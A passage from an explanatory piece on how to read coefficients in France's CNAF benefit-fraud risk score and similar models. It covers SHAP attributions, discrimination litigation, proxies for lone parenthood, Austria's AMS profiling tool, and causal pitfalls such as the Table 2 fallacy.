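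Data scientists usually call these figures SHAP values, after the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The paper's formula for linear models uses the intercept as the starting point. But adding the figures to the starting point gives the correct raw score only if the starting point is the average raw score, which equals the intercept when, for example, every variable has an average of zero.

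A categorical variable's total contribution does not depend on the reference category. If lone parents were the reference, the household's coefficient for family status would be 0 and the sample average would be −0.35, so the contribution would still be +0.35. But software that treats each dummy as a separate variable can produce different lists depending on the reference. With couples with children as the reference, the list would show +0.43 for being a lone parent and a total of −0.08 for not belonging to the other categories. With lone parents as the reference, the largest entry would be +0.20 for not being a couple with children, and being a lone parent would not appear in the list. An agency that sends people such explanations should first add up the contributions of each variable's dummies.

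### Compared with whom?

A variable's contribution to a score depends on the comparison population. Being a lone parent adds 0.35 to the household's raw score compared with the whole sample, 0.53 compared with couples with children, and nothing compared with other lone parents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no method of this kind is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the comparison population along with the results. For a household near the top of an inspector's list, a comparison with all 13.8 million households explains why it scores above average, but not why the inspector chose it over others near the top, many of which share its most important characteristics.

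The result also depends on whether the analyst is explaining the raw score, the probability or a decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) defines a separate Shapley value for each. Suppose a household without characteristics A and B has a raw score of −3, and A adds 1 to that score and B adds 3. The agency flags every household with a probability of at least 0.6.

| Characteristics | Raw score | Risk score | Flagged? |
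|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 5% | No |
| A only | −2 | 12% | No |
| B only | 0 | 50% | No |
| Both | 1 | 73% | Yes |

For the raw score, A gets 25% of the credit and B gets 75%. For the probability, A adds 7 percentage points if it comes first and 23 if it comes second, an average of 15, while B adds an average of 53, so A gets 22% of the credit. For the decision, each gets half, because the household crosses the cut-off only with both. Someone contesting a flag could fairly say that A mattered as much as B, even though A's coefficient is a third the size of B's.

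### When variables are related

If variables are correlated, knowing one also provides information about the others. For example, a household on the RSA probably has low earnings. Analysts disagree about whether a variable's contribution should include this indirect information. "Observational" Shapley values include it, while "interventional" ones ignore it and always equal β(x − average) in a linear model.

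*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares interventional and conditional contributions using a model whose score is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Each variable has an average of 0, and the case to explain has a value of 1 for each. The interventional contributions are 1, 2 and 3. For the conditional contributions, suppose x₂ and x₃ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ. Learning x₂ first adds 2 + 3ρ to the expected score, because x₃ is probably high as well, while learning it after x₃ adds only 2 − 2ρ. The average over the two orders is 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and, by the same calculation, 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. As the correlation approaches 1, both contributions approach 2.5, although the coefficients are still 2 and 3.

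Observational values can even credit a variable that the model does not contain. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received credit because it is correlated with the variables that were. Such credit could help an auditor look for a hidden dependence on a characteristic that an agency has left out, such as sex or nationality in CNAF's 2026 model. It would be misleading in a letter to a household, because changing that characteristic on the file would not change the score.

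In another test, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's variables by each type of Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a variable's interventional contribution is the amount the log-odds fall when that variable is set to its average. The test supports using β(x − average) to explain how a model computed a score, but applicants can't set their age or credit history to the average.

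The observational values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. In real gene data with a simulated drug response, they identified more of the 40 genes that Chen and colleagues had chosen as causes. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, and the observational values assigned some importance to the others.

### The journalists' profiles

Without access to real files, Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde tried to find out what drove CNAF's scores. They focused on the model in use from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 variables with more than 100 possible values between them. The coefficients ranged from −0.81 to +0.89, so no single value could multiply the odds by more than about 2.4 or reduce them by more than 56% relative to a coefficient of zero. High scores therefore came from combinations of values, which the journalists examined by building profiles.

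For each profile, they fixed a few variables, such as having children and a certain income, and set all the others to the values that gave the lowest and highest possible raw scores. They then averaged the logistic curve between those two limits, a and b:

average risk score = [ln(1 + e^b) − ln(1 + e^a)] / (b − a)

A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66. The cut-off for a check was about 0.6, so Lighthouse Reports described the second profile as already past it.

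The formula treats every raw score between the limits as equally likely, so its results are not the average scores of real households. A household reaches the upper limit only if every other variable has its worst possible value. When both limits are far from zero, the result is close to the share of the range above zero. For the full range of raw scores that Lighthouse Reports gives, from −12.89 to 9.83, the result is 0.43. Only about 11% of households in CNAF's 2018 sample were in the target, so a typical score was probably much lower.

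Comparing the profiles is more informative than the figures themselves. Under the same method, the worker with disability benefits had far more ways to reach a high score than the family with a stable income. Lighthouse Reports adds that the family would pass the cut-off only if nearly all of its other variables raised its score. An average of 0.33 suggests a slightly weaker condition, in which the family needs a raw score about 70% of the way from its lowest possible value to its highest.

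The journalists acknowledge that they did not know how the variables were related. For example, having a child aged 12 to 18 raised the score and being over 34 lowered it, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34. Some real groups may therefore score higher or lower than their profiles suggest. CNAF could have resolved this uncertainty by publishing the distribution of actual scores for each profile.

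The result for disability benefits may not apply to later models. In the 2018 model, households that received the disability allowance on the basis of quarterly income had an odds ratio of 0.5 compared with households that were not entitled to it. The 2026 model has no disability variable, because CNAF dropped the ones it had considered during statistical selection.

### From the score to a check

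Since January 2026, a household's score has also depended on the date. Model 2 is gradually replacing model 1 until March 2027, so the most influential variables change even when the coefficients and the household's file do not. The variable that marks quarterly declarations exists only in model 1. Its odds ratio of 1.9 can raise a probability by at most 16 percentage points, from 42% to 58%. In most of the country, that meant at most 9 points of the final score in January 2026 and 2 points by early December. Uncorroborated downward corrections of pre-filled income, with an odds ratio of 2.9, count only in model 2. Their maximum effect on the final score grew from 11 points to 23 over the same period. A household can't add raw-score contributions across the two models, because CNAF averages the models' probabilities.

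Even a complete explanation of a household's final score would not fully explain why it was checked, because that also depends on how many checks CNAF carries out. CNAF carried out 254,158 score-based checks in 2021, according to La Quadrature du Net, or about 1.9% of the households on its books. The 166,000 checks in 2024 amounted to 1.2%. A household just inside the top 2% could therefore have expected a check in 2021 but not in 2024, with the same score. CNAF expects to move staff towards score-based checks as pre-filling makes other checks unnecessary, which would lead to checks on households with lower scores.

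Inspectors also use information that is not in the model. CNAF left the address out of the 2026 model because no benefit rule could justify including it. But where a household lives can still affect its chance of an in-person visit, because inspectors plan their rounds to reduce travel. About a third of score-based checks in 2024 were in-person visits.

According to CNAF's minutes, 37% of files that scored 0.9 or more under the 2018 model went unchecked for twelve months, which suggests that decisions to check are not automatic. But the figure may partly reflect a rule rather than inspectors' judgement, if it includes households that were protected from another score-based check because they had recently had one. This protection lasted 18 months if the earlier check had changed the household's payments and 12 months if it had not. Since March 2026, the minimum has been 24 months. The figure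 could also reflect a shortage of inspectors in some offices.

La Quadrature du Net argues that the score is in effect the decision, because nearly every file in the top 1% gets checked. It cites a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency Schufa, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as a decision under data protection law. CNAF replies that an inspector, not the score, opens each check. For the top 1%, the evidence favours La Quadrature du Net, since inspectors there have little discretion. Further down the list, the score may only make a household a candidate for a check. CNAF plans to track the share of files still unchecked after several months, by score and by population, which would show where on the list inspectors' choices begin to matter.

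## Can coefficients show whether a model treats a group unfairly?

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon its scoring of households (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024). The plaintiffs now cite odds ratios as evidence of direct discrimination, but this is their fallback argument. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, filed in December 2025, their main arguments, which do not need odds ratios, are that the scoring is disproportionate, that it breaks the EU's ban on fully automated decisions, and that it discriminates indirectly.

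A French law of 27 May 2008 defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a listed characteristic, such as sex, family situation, disability or vulnerability due to one's economic situation. Indirect discrimination can arise from a rule that never mentions the characteristic, if the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An authority can defend such a rule by showing that it is a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate end. That defence is generally much more limited when the discrimination is direct, so it matters which kind an odds ratio can prove.

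### The argument from odds ratios

The plaintiffs' argument has four steps:

1. The model contains a variable that describes a protected characteristic. One example is whether the main claimant's partner is out of work, which the plaintiffs link to family situation and economic vulnerability.
2. The variable has an odds ratio above 1 (here 1.3 in both models), so it raises the score.
3. A higher score makes a check more likely.
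4. A check is unfavourable treatment.

In its January 2026 brief, La Quadrature du Net treats the first two steps as enough to establish direct discrimination. The other two steps also need evidence. The best evidence for the third comes from CNAF, which told the court what share of households it checked within twelve months of scoring them with the 2018 model.

| Risk score | Checked within twelve months |
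|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

If the new scores led to checks at the same rates, an odds ratio of 1.3 would matter a lot to some households and very little to others. It would raise a score of 0.65 to 0.71, into a band where CNAF checked almost twice as many households. A score of 0.85 would rise only to 0.88 and stay in the same band. The plaintiffs add that the table understates the score's influence because it combines local offices that start checking at different scores.

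On the fourth step, CNAF told the court that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, disagreed. La Quadrature du Net quotes the ombudsman calling checks a source of worry, an intrusion into private life and a possible stigma.

The first step is open to doubt. CNAF denies that being a student, being economically inactive or receiving housing aid is a protected characteristic. The plaintiffs reply that all three are associated with economic vulnerability, and that inactive people have no income. But the official definition of inactivity covers everyone who is neither employed nor unemployed, including pensioners, who do have an income. An inactive person's partner may also earn a good salary.

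The second step depends on the reference category, as family status showed in the 2018 model. For income in model 1 of the 2026 system, the reference category is no income at all, with an odds ratio of 1, while incomes of 0.6 to 1.5 times the minimum wage have an odds ratio of 1.1. Under the plaintiffs' test, the model would discriminate against people with these incomes but not against people with none, who are surely more vulnerable. In practice, La Quadrature du Net does not apply the test so literally. Its brief compares the 1.1 with the 0.5 for households on twice the minimum wage, so the lower earners have 2.2 times the odds of otherwise identical higher earners. This comparison is the stronger argument, and changing the reference category would not affect it.

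### CNAF's defence and the ombudsman's view

CNAF replies that it needs the variables to calculate benefits and to establish who belongs to a household. The plaintiffs answer that using family situation to calculate a payment does not treat anyone unfavourably, but using it to decide whom to inspect can. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger, because a lawful reason to hold a fact does not justify every use of it. CNAF's point could still matter to whether two households are in a comparable situation, since a household that must declare its income every quarter has more chances to make a mistake than one that declares nothing.

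CNAF also argues that targeting serves a legitimate aim, which mainly answers the claim of indirect discrimination. In observations dated 3 October 2025, the ombudsman accepted that fighting fraud and managing public money well are legitimate aims, but found that CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve them. The ombudsman concluded that CNAF had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. This conclusion supports the plaintiffs' main claim but does not endorse their test for odds ratios. In April 2026, the ombudsman's report on benefit fraud (Défenseur des droits, 2026) called the justification for such differences in treatment approximate.

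The ombudsman's conclusion depends on the burden of proof having shifted to CNAF, which happens under French law once plaintiffs present facts that suggest discrimination. CNAF objected that the rule does not apply without identified victims, but according to the minutes of its own ethics working group, which includes outside members, CNAF has to demonstrate that its models do not discriminate. The rule matters here because CNAF had refused to release the code of the 2018 model, so the plaintiffs had to build their case on odds ratios from the 2010 and 2014 versions.

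The plaintiffs used current figures from the 2026 model to support one more fallback request, that the court strike down the scoring from January 2026 onwards if it rejects their other requests. Ten more organisations have joined the case, and the plaintiffs want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

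### Lone parents, with an odds ratio of 1

The 2026 model has no variable for lone parenthood. The closest is the one for the employment of the main claimant and partner, in which 98% of lone-parent families fall in the reference category, "other situation". Its odds ratio is 1, so a test based on ratios above 1 would find nothing to object to. The working group likewise concluded that this variable does not discriminate directly against lone parents. Yet the minutes also contain these figures:

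| Group of households | Lone parents' share |
|---|---|
| All households (calculated) | about 16% |
| Households with a large, long overpayment | 27% |
| Highest 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Highest 5% of scores, model 1 | 43% |
| Highest 5% of scores, model 2 | 40% |
| Highest 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

The first row follows from the overpayment rates of 31% for lone parents and 18% for all households. If lone parents account for 27% of the overpayments, they must make up 0.27 × 18/31, or about 16%, of households. About 14% of lone-parent families are therefore in the top 5% of households ranked by model 1, compared with 3.4% of other households.

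Lone parents' share of the highest scores is well above their 27% share of overpayments, but this alone doesn't prove that the model exaggerates their risk. A modest difference between two groups' average scores has a larger effect on their shares near the top of a ranking. If the raw scores of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, and lone parents' average were about 0.73 standard deviations higher, they would make up 43% of the top 5% and 54% of the top 1%. The second figure is not far from the 49% that CNAF found with the 2018 model.

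The disparity therefore depends on how many checks CNAF carries out. The working group expected lone parents to make up about half of those checked if CNAF checked 1% of its 13.8 million households, and 40% to 43% if it checked 5%. Checking 5% would look fairer by this measure, but it would raise the number of lone-parent families checked from about 68,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

### How other variables carry the difference

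A proxy is a variable that carries information about a characteristic without measuring it directly. Model 1 has several for lone parenthood. For a lone parent who has received more than 560 euros a month of RSA over the past year (odds ratio 1.8), files quarterly declarations (1.9) and receives between 200 and 1,400 euros a month in benefits overall (1.5), the ratios multiply to 5.1. A couple in which both partners work (0.8), with twice the minimum wage (0.5), few benefits and no quarterly declarations, has a combined ratio of 0.4. If the rest of their files are the same, the lone parent has about 13 times the couple's odds.

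The RSA bands are a particularly good proxy. A single person without children or other income is usually in the narrow middle band, where the odds ratio is 1.2. The RSA is higher for people with children, so a lone parent with no other income would normally be in the top band, where the ratio is 1.8. The RSA variable alone therefore makes the lone parent's odds 1.5 times those of the single person without children.

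CNAF's change of model is a rough test of what happens when an agency removes a protected variable. The 2018 model included family status, with an odds ratio of 1.7 for lone parents relative to couples with children. CNAF left family status out of model 1, but lone parents' share of the top 5% stayed at 43%, so removing the variable did not remove the disparity. Because CNAF changed other variables at the same time, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing family status.

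Part of the reason is that that coefficient accounted for less than half of the difference between the two groups. In the 2018 sample, about 18.7% of lone parents and 6.6% of couples with children were in the target, a raw odds ratio of 3.3. This is a difference of 1.18 on the raw-score scale, and the coefficient of 0.53 is 45% of it. The rest came mostly from variables such as earnings and time on the RSA, which would have kept separating the two groups even if the model had not been refitted.

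Refitting the model without a variable also moves part of that variable's effect into the coefficients of related variables, just as a raw coefficient includes the effects of variables related to it. Suppose lone parents make up 40% of RSA recipients and 10% of other households. In a model with only these two variables, removing the lone-parent variable would add about 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.16 to the RSA coefficient, which multiplies its odds ratio by 1.17. A childless person on the RSA would then receive part of an increase in predicted odds that previously applied only to lone parents.

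An agency can prevent this transfer by including the protected variable when it fits the model and then giving everyone the same value for it when it calculates scores. The difference that was already in the other variables would remain. To remove that too, CNAF would have to give up or weaken the variables for income and benefits. The working group considered these variables unavoidable in a system of means-tested benefits and saw random selection as the only alternative, but CNAF could also select some households at random and others by score. The plaintiffs also suggest using criteria that staff would design to catch serious fraud.

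Proxies can affect groups that an agency never meant to single out. The 2026 model has no variable for nationality, but a CNAF study of all recipients in 2024 found that households with a claimant or partner from outside the EU were over-represented among the highest scores. So were lone-parent families headed by women, although the model doesn't include sex either. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF now calls this study unreliable. The plaintiffs point out that it covers all recipients, so sampling error can't explain the result. The top 5% contains far more households than CNAF checks, but most categories in the study made up similar shares of the top 5% under the 2018 model and of the households CNAF checked in 2024. The working group asked for an analysis of nationality and disability like the one for lone parents.

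### Austria's coefficient for women

The Austrian employment service (AMS) openly used protected characteristics. In 2018 its contractor, the research firm Synthesis Forschung, published a sample of the coefficients. Each coefficient below compares a job seeker with an otherwise identical person in the reference category (men, Austrian citizens, people under 30, and people without care duties or a health impairment).

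| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds ratio for finding work |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 1.17 |

The dispute centred on women, but the deductions for age and health were about five times as large as the deduction for being a woman. The variable for care duties is harder to defend than any of these because it applied only to women. A mother with care duties had predicted odds 0.75 times those of an otherwise identical father, however much childcare he did.

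A negative coefficient could help one woman and harm another, depending on the model and on how close each was to a cut-off. The middle group, B, had the best access to training. People in group A were supposed to find work without much help, and those in group C would mainly get cheaper counselling and support. In the seven-month model, a negative coefficient could keep a woman out of group A and so help her to get training. In the two-year model, it could move her from B to C and make training harder to get.

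Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the tool partly by arguing that the coefficients described disadvantages that already existed in the labour market, that a lower score often led to more support, and that caseworkers could overrule the result. The first argument explains where the −0.14 came from, but it doesn't justify giving less help to the people whom employers already treat worst. The second is right at the upper cut-off but not at the lower one, where a lower score leads to less support. The third depends on how often caseworkers with little time would overrule the result.

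The legal dispute was about data protection, and none of the rulings described here decided whether the coefficient for women was discriminatory. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the tool from January 2021, when it was due to be introduced nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined how far the score would determine caseworkers' decisions. That question had become more pressing after the EU court's Schufa judgment, which the French plaintiffs also cite.

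### Which group bears the errors?

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, tested the Austrian model on data about young job seekers in Vienna. They compared its predictions with what happened to these people, calculated fairness measures for different groups, and tried several ways to reduce the differences. The model would have misclassified more than 30% of the job seekers, which they considered too inaccurate for practical use. It also tended to wrongly place women in the group with high chances of finding work, which had low priority for support.

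The −0.14 measures how the model scores a woman relative to an otherwise identical man, while an error is the difference between the model's prediction for her and her actual outcome. Someone who had seen only the coefficient would probably have expected the opposite error, an underestimate for women. The women in the study could have had other characteristics that raised their scores too far. The results come from young people in one city, so they may not apply to the rest of the country or to older job seekers.

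Correcting this kind of error could even require a larger deduction. Suppose a model predicts that every woman in some group has a 70% chance of finding work, but only 62% of them do. To lower the prediction to 62%, the analyst would have to subtract a further 0.36 from their raw scores, which changes the coefficient for women from −0.14 to −0.50. The new coefficient would look much worse in a newspaper, but it would stop the model from overestimating women's chances and denying some of them support. Achterhold and colleagues found that most of their correction methods made the model fairer without making it less accurate.

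A dummy variable for a group also provides a useful guarantee. In an ordinary maximum likelihood fit, the coefficient settles at the value for which:

sum of predicted probabilities in the group = number of outcomes in the group

If a logistic regression includes a dummy variable for a group, its average prediction for that group matches the group's actual rate in the data used to fit the model, though not necessarily in later data. CNAF's 2018 model had a dummy for lone parents. The 2026 model includes them in "other situation", a category that contains 68% of households, and the match is guaranteed only for the category as a whole. The average score of lone parents could be 28% or 34% instead of the actual 31%, with errors in the opposite direction for other households in the category. By removing the variable, CNAF avoided using lone parenthood directly but lost this protection against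 misjudging lone parents' risk.

Scores that are equally accurate for both groups can still produce unequal error rates. Suppose CNAF checked everyone in the top 5% of model 1, and half of the households checked in each group turned out to have no large overpayment. About 10% of lone parents without a large overpayment would have been checked, compared with 2% of other households without one, because lone parents are much more likely to have high scores. The coefficients can't settle whether this difference is acceptable, which depends on how much weight a court gives to the burden on people who made no serious mistake.

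The choice of target matters too. The working group discussed a threshold of 1,000 euros instead of 600, but CNAF could not estimate the consequences without building a new model. The published coefficients depend on the 600-euro threshold and on the decision to look for overpayments and not underpayments.

Coefficients show whether a score uses a characteristic directly, provided they compare two actual categories. The effect on a group has to be measured by its share of the people selected, and errors can be found only by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group. CNAF could check for errors with its random survey of 12,000 files. The 5% with the highest scores would be 600 households, about 258 of them lone-parent families. If around half of the lone parents and half of the others in that 5% had a large overpayment, the survey could detect a difference of roughly eight percentage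 points between the two groups' rates. CNAF would have to score each file with a version of the model fitted without that file, since a model tends to look more accurate on the data used to fit it.

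## When does a coefficient describe an effect on the outcome?

In the 2026 model, households whose files a legal guardian manages have an odds ratio of 0.3. In a comment beside the figure, CNAF attributes this to guardians helping with declarations, which prevents mistakes. This causal reading of the coefficient implies that giving a guardian to a household without one, and changing nothing else, would cut its odds of a large overpayment by 70%. It follows from the formula only that the household's predicted odds would fall by that much.

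The causal reading is correct only under further conditions:

- The change must be a definite action that someone could take.
- Apart from the variables in the model, households with and without the characteristic must not differ in anything else that influences overpayments.
- The model must not hold fixed anything through which the characteristic acts, if the reader wants its total effect.
- The characteristic must come before the overpayment and not result from it.

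The model must also have the right form, and the sample must contain comparable households of both kinds. CNAF's 12,000 files can't confirm that the condition about other differences between households is met, because CNAF may never have recorded some of those differences.

### What adjustment does to a coefficient

Epidemiologists write down such assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An invented diagram for in-work benefit and overpayments could contain these arrows:

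- unstable earnings → in-work benefit, and unstable earnings → overpayment
- in-work benefit → quarterly declarations → overpayment
- in-work benefit → staff review of the file ← overpayment

Unstable earnings are a confounder and quarterly declarations are a mediator. The staff review is a common consequence, also called a collider because two arrows meet there. Each example below uses one line of the diagram and invented numbers.

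Suppose the benefit has no effect, but unstable earnings lead people both to claim it and to make mistakes. Among 1,000 households with steady earnings, 20% receive the benefit, and 10% of recipients and non-recipients alike have an overpayment. Among 1,000 households with unstable earnings, 60% receive the benefit, and 40% of both groups have an overpayment. Overall, 32.5% of recipients have an overpayment, compared with 20% of other households, an odds ratio of 1.93. Adding unstable earnings to the model lowers the odds ratio to 1, the correct value.

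Now suppose that earnings play no part, and that the benefit causes overpayments only because recipients must file quarterly declarations. All recipients file them, as do 30% of other households. Overpayments occur in 30% of households that file and 10% of those that don't. The overpayment rates are therefore 30% for recipients and 16% for other households. The benefit's total effect, as an odds ratio, is 2.25. If the analyst adds declarations to the model, the ratio again falls to 1. This correctly describes the benefit's effect other than through declarations, but an official would be wrong to conclude that the benefit causes no overpayments.

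Suppose that a staff review is a common consequence of receiving a benefit and having an overpayment, and that 20% of households have an overpayment with or without the benefit. Staff review 10% of files with neither the benefit nor an overpayment, 50% of files with one of them and 90% of files with both. Among reviewed files, 31% of recipients have an overpayment, compared with 56% of other households, because a reviewed file without the benefit is more likely to have been reviewed for another reason, such as an overpayment. The odds ratio is 0.36 among both reviewed and unreviewed files, so a model that includes the review would make the benefit look strongly protective against overpayments.

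| Variable added to the model | True total effect of the benefit | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable earnings (confounder) | 1 (none) | 1.93 | 1 |
| Quarterly declarations (mediator) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Staff review (common consequence) | 1 (none) | 1 | 0.36 |

In both the confounder and the mediator examples, the analyst sees a ratio of about 2 that disappears after adjustment. Adjustment is correct only for the confounder, and the analyst can tell the two apart only by knowing which variable influences which.

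Model 1 includes a marker of quarterly declarations, so its odds ratio of 2.7 for in-work benefit above 250 euros leaves out at least one way the benefit could cause overpayments. The model captures some of the instability in earnings through changes in RSA entitlement and in self-employment, but doesn't measure it directly, so the 2.7 probably also includes some confounding. These two errors go in opposite directions, and the table doesn't show which is larger.

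CNAF excluded earlier checks and litigation from the 2026 model for ethical reasons. This also removed the variables most likely to be common consequences of overpayments and other predictors. A household may go to litigation because CNAF has demanded money back, so part of the 3.3 for litigation in the 2018 model could reflect overpayments leading to litigation.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in a first table and list the coefficients of a model in a second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading every line of the second table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke over ten years. They assume that age influences smoking, HIV and stroke, and that smoking influences HIV and stroke. Age and smoking are then confounders, so the model includes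 them:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If the diagram and the model are right, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds. But HIV mediates part of smoking's effect, so β₂ is only the part that does not pass through HIV. β₃ leaves out any effect of age that passes through smoking or HIV. Estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone.

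The problem gets worse if something that nobody measured, such as heavy drinking, influences both smoking and stroke. β₁ remains valid because drinking is related to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. But β₂ now mixes the effects of smoking and drinking. β₃ is also biased, even though drinking is unrelated to age in this example. Age and drinking both influence smoking, so they become related among people who smoke the same amount. The analyst can't avoid this bias by leaving smoking out, because the model needs it to estimate the effect of HIV correctly.

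Westreich and Greenland assume that strokes are rare so that non-collapsibility can't noticeably change the odds ratios. CNAF's target covers 18% of files, so non-collapsibility would further complicate interpreting its model's coefficients.

DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page on a causal diagram website, concludes that readers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a model as a total effect. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, add that no reasonable assumptions would make every coefficient a causal effect at once. They want analysts to decide whether a question is descriptive, predictive or causal before choosing a model.

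One of Carlin and Moreno-Betancur's cautionary examples is a study of childhood asthma in Tasmania that Carlin had worked on. An automatic procedure selected the variables, and the resulting odds ratios were 3.86 for a child's hay fever, 2.63 for the mother's asthma and 1.26 for her smoking. The original paper called the allergic conditions "independent risk factors", a phrase they now find unclear. If a child inherits a tendency to allergies from an asthmatic mother, hay fever may be an early sign of it. Holding hay fever fixed would then hide part of the mother's influence, and curing the hay fever might do nothing to prevent asthma.

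CNAF's model is built to predict, so unlike the HIV model, it has no coefficient that its designers set out to estimate properly. A statistical selection procedure like CNAF's keeps a good predictor whether it causes overpayments, results from them or is a sign of something else. It can also drop a real cause when another variable predicts equally well. Disability benefits dropped out of the 2026 model in this way, so their absence is not evidence that they have no effect on overpayments.

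### CNAF's explanations

CNAF's comments are worth taking seriously because its staff know the benefit rules, and some of the explanations follow from those rules. A household that receives 80 euros a month could reach the 600-euro threshold only if it was entitled to nothing for eight months, while one that receives 1,400 euros a month could reach it with a proportionally much smaller error. Larger benefits therefore make it easier to meet the definition, but this doesn't mean that the households who receive them make more mistakes.

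The comment on children over 19 is also convincing. A child stops counting as a dependant once they earn more than 55% of the minimum wage, and older children are more likely to have a job. Several benefits also end at age 20 or 21. CNAF could check children's earnings automatically. The odds ratios of 1.5 and 2.1 suggest where to look for errors, but they don't measure how many errors this check would prevent.

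Other explanations fit less well. CNAF attributes the odds ratio of 0.8 for two-earner couples to the smaller benefits they usually receive. However, the model already includes total benefits, grouped into bands, so the 0.8 compares these couples with other households in the same band. Smaller benefits would help explain why only 8% of two-earner couples were in the target, but they can explain the 0.8 only through differences within bands, such as the wide one from 200 to 1,400 euros.

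CNAF's comment on student housing is hard to reconcile with the target. It describes students who say they will keep their accommodation over the summer, then leave and continue to receive housing aid. The target requires an overpayment to last six months, so one that lasted only for the summer would not count. The explanation works if the payments often continue well into the next academic year, which CNAF could check from the dates.

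For households with a partner who is out of work, the direction of cause and effect is doubtful. CNAF explains the odds ratio of 1.3 by the risk that people forget to report the partner's new job. When that happens, the omission that causes the overpayment also leaves the partner recorded as out of work. The coefficient is still useful for choosing files to check, but it doesn't show that unemployment makes people careless with forms.

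The guardianship comment gives only one of several possible explanations. People with a guardian may have simpler benefit cases, with a steady income, the same home for years and no children living with them. Many may receive a disability benefit, which the model doesn't include, so guardianship could stand in for it. The coefficient is also uncertain, because guardians manage about 360 of the sampled files and only about 22 of those were in the target. The rough formula used earlier gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.5.

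Comparing CNAF's two models gives a weak test of why the odds ratio is 0.3. Pre-filled declarations now give everyone some of the help a guardian provides, so if help with declaring income were the main reason, the odds ratio should be closer to 1 in model 2, but it is 0.3 in both. This favours the explanation that these households have simpler circumstances, though guardians' help may still matter because they also report moves and other changes that pre-filling doesn't cover.

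CNAF explains the figure for the support plan (0.9) by saying that recipients on a plan are in regular contact with its staff and so forget fewer declarations. Chance alone could produce a figure this close to 1. People on a plan may also have fewer earnings to declare than other RSA recipients, and so less to get wrong. Those who keep to a plan may already have been better organised before they started it.

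A successful plan could even increase overpayments, because someone who gets a job has new earnings to declare. The model holds income fixed, so it leaves out much of this effect. The plan could increase overpayments overall even if regular contact prevents some mistakes, though getting someone a job may be well worth an occasional error.

This matters for CNAF's planned prevention programme, which is a causal use of the model, though not for choosing files for inspection. If CNAF paid for guardian-style help with declarations and the 0.3 came mostly from simpler circumstances, the help would achieve much less than CNAF would expect from that figure.

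### COVID-19 risks in a French decree

In 2020 the French government relied partly on a table of this kind to decide which workers needed protection from COVID-19. The table came from *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020), which linked the medical records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from the disease. It used hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time and are close to odds ratios when deaths are rare.

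Current smokers had a higher death rate than people who had never smoked when the model included only age and sex. After adjustment for all the other variables, the hazard ratio fell to 0.89 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.97), as if smoking protected people. The drop came mainly from adjusting for chronic respiratory disease. Smoking can cause lung disease, which can make COVID-19 more deadly, so this adjustment removed part of smoking's possible effect from the ratio. When Williamson and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio was 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18). They warned readers not to interpret the 0.89 causally and concluded that any increase in risk from smoking was probably small.

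That warning appeared in the published version, after criticism of an earlier draft. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020), in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, objected to the draft's description of "a slight protective effect" in current smokers, which people on Twitter were already repeating. They called the claim a classic Table 2 fallacy and urged the researchers to improve or remove the table.

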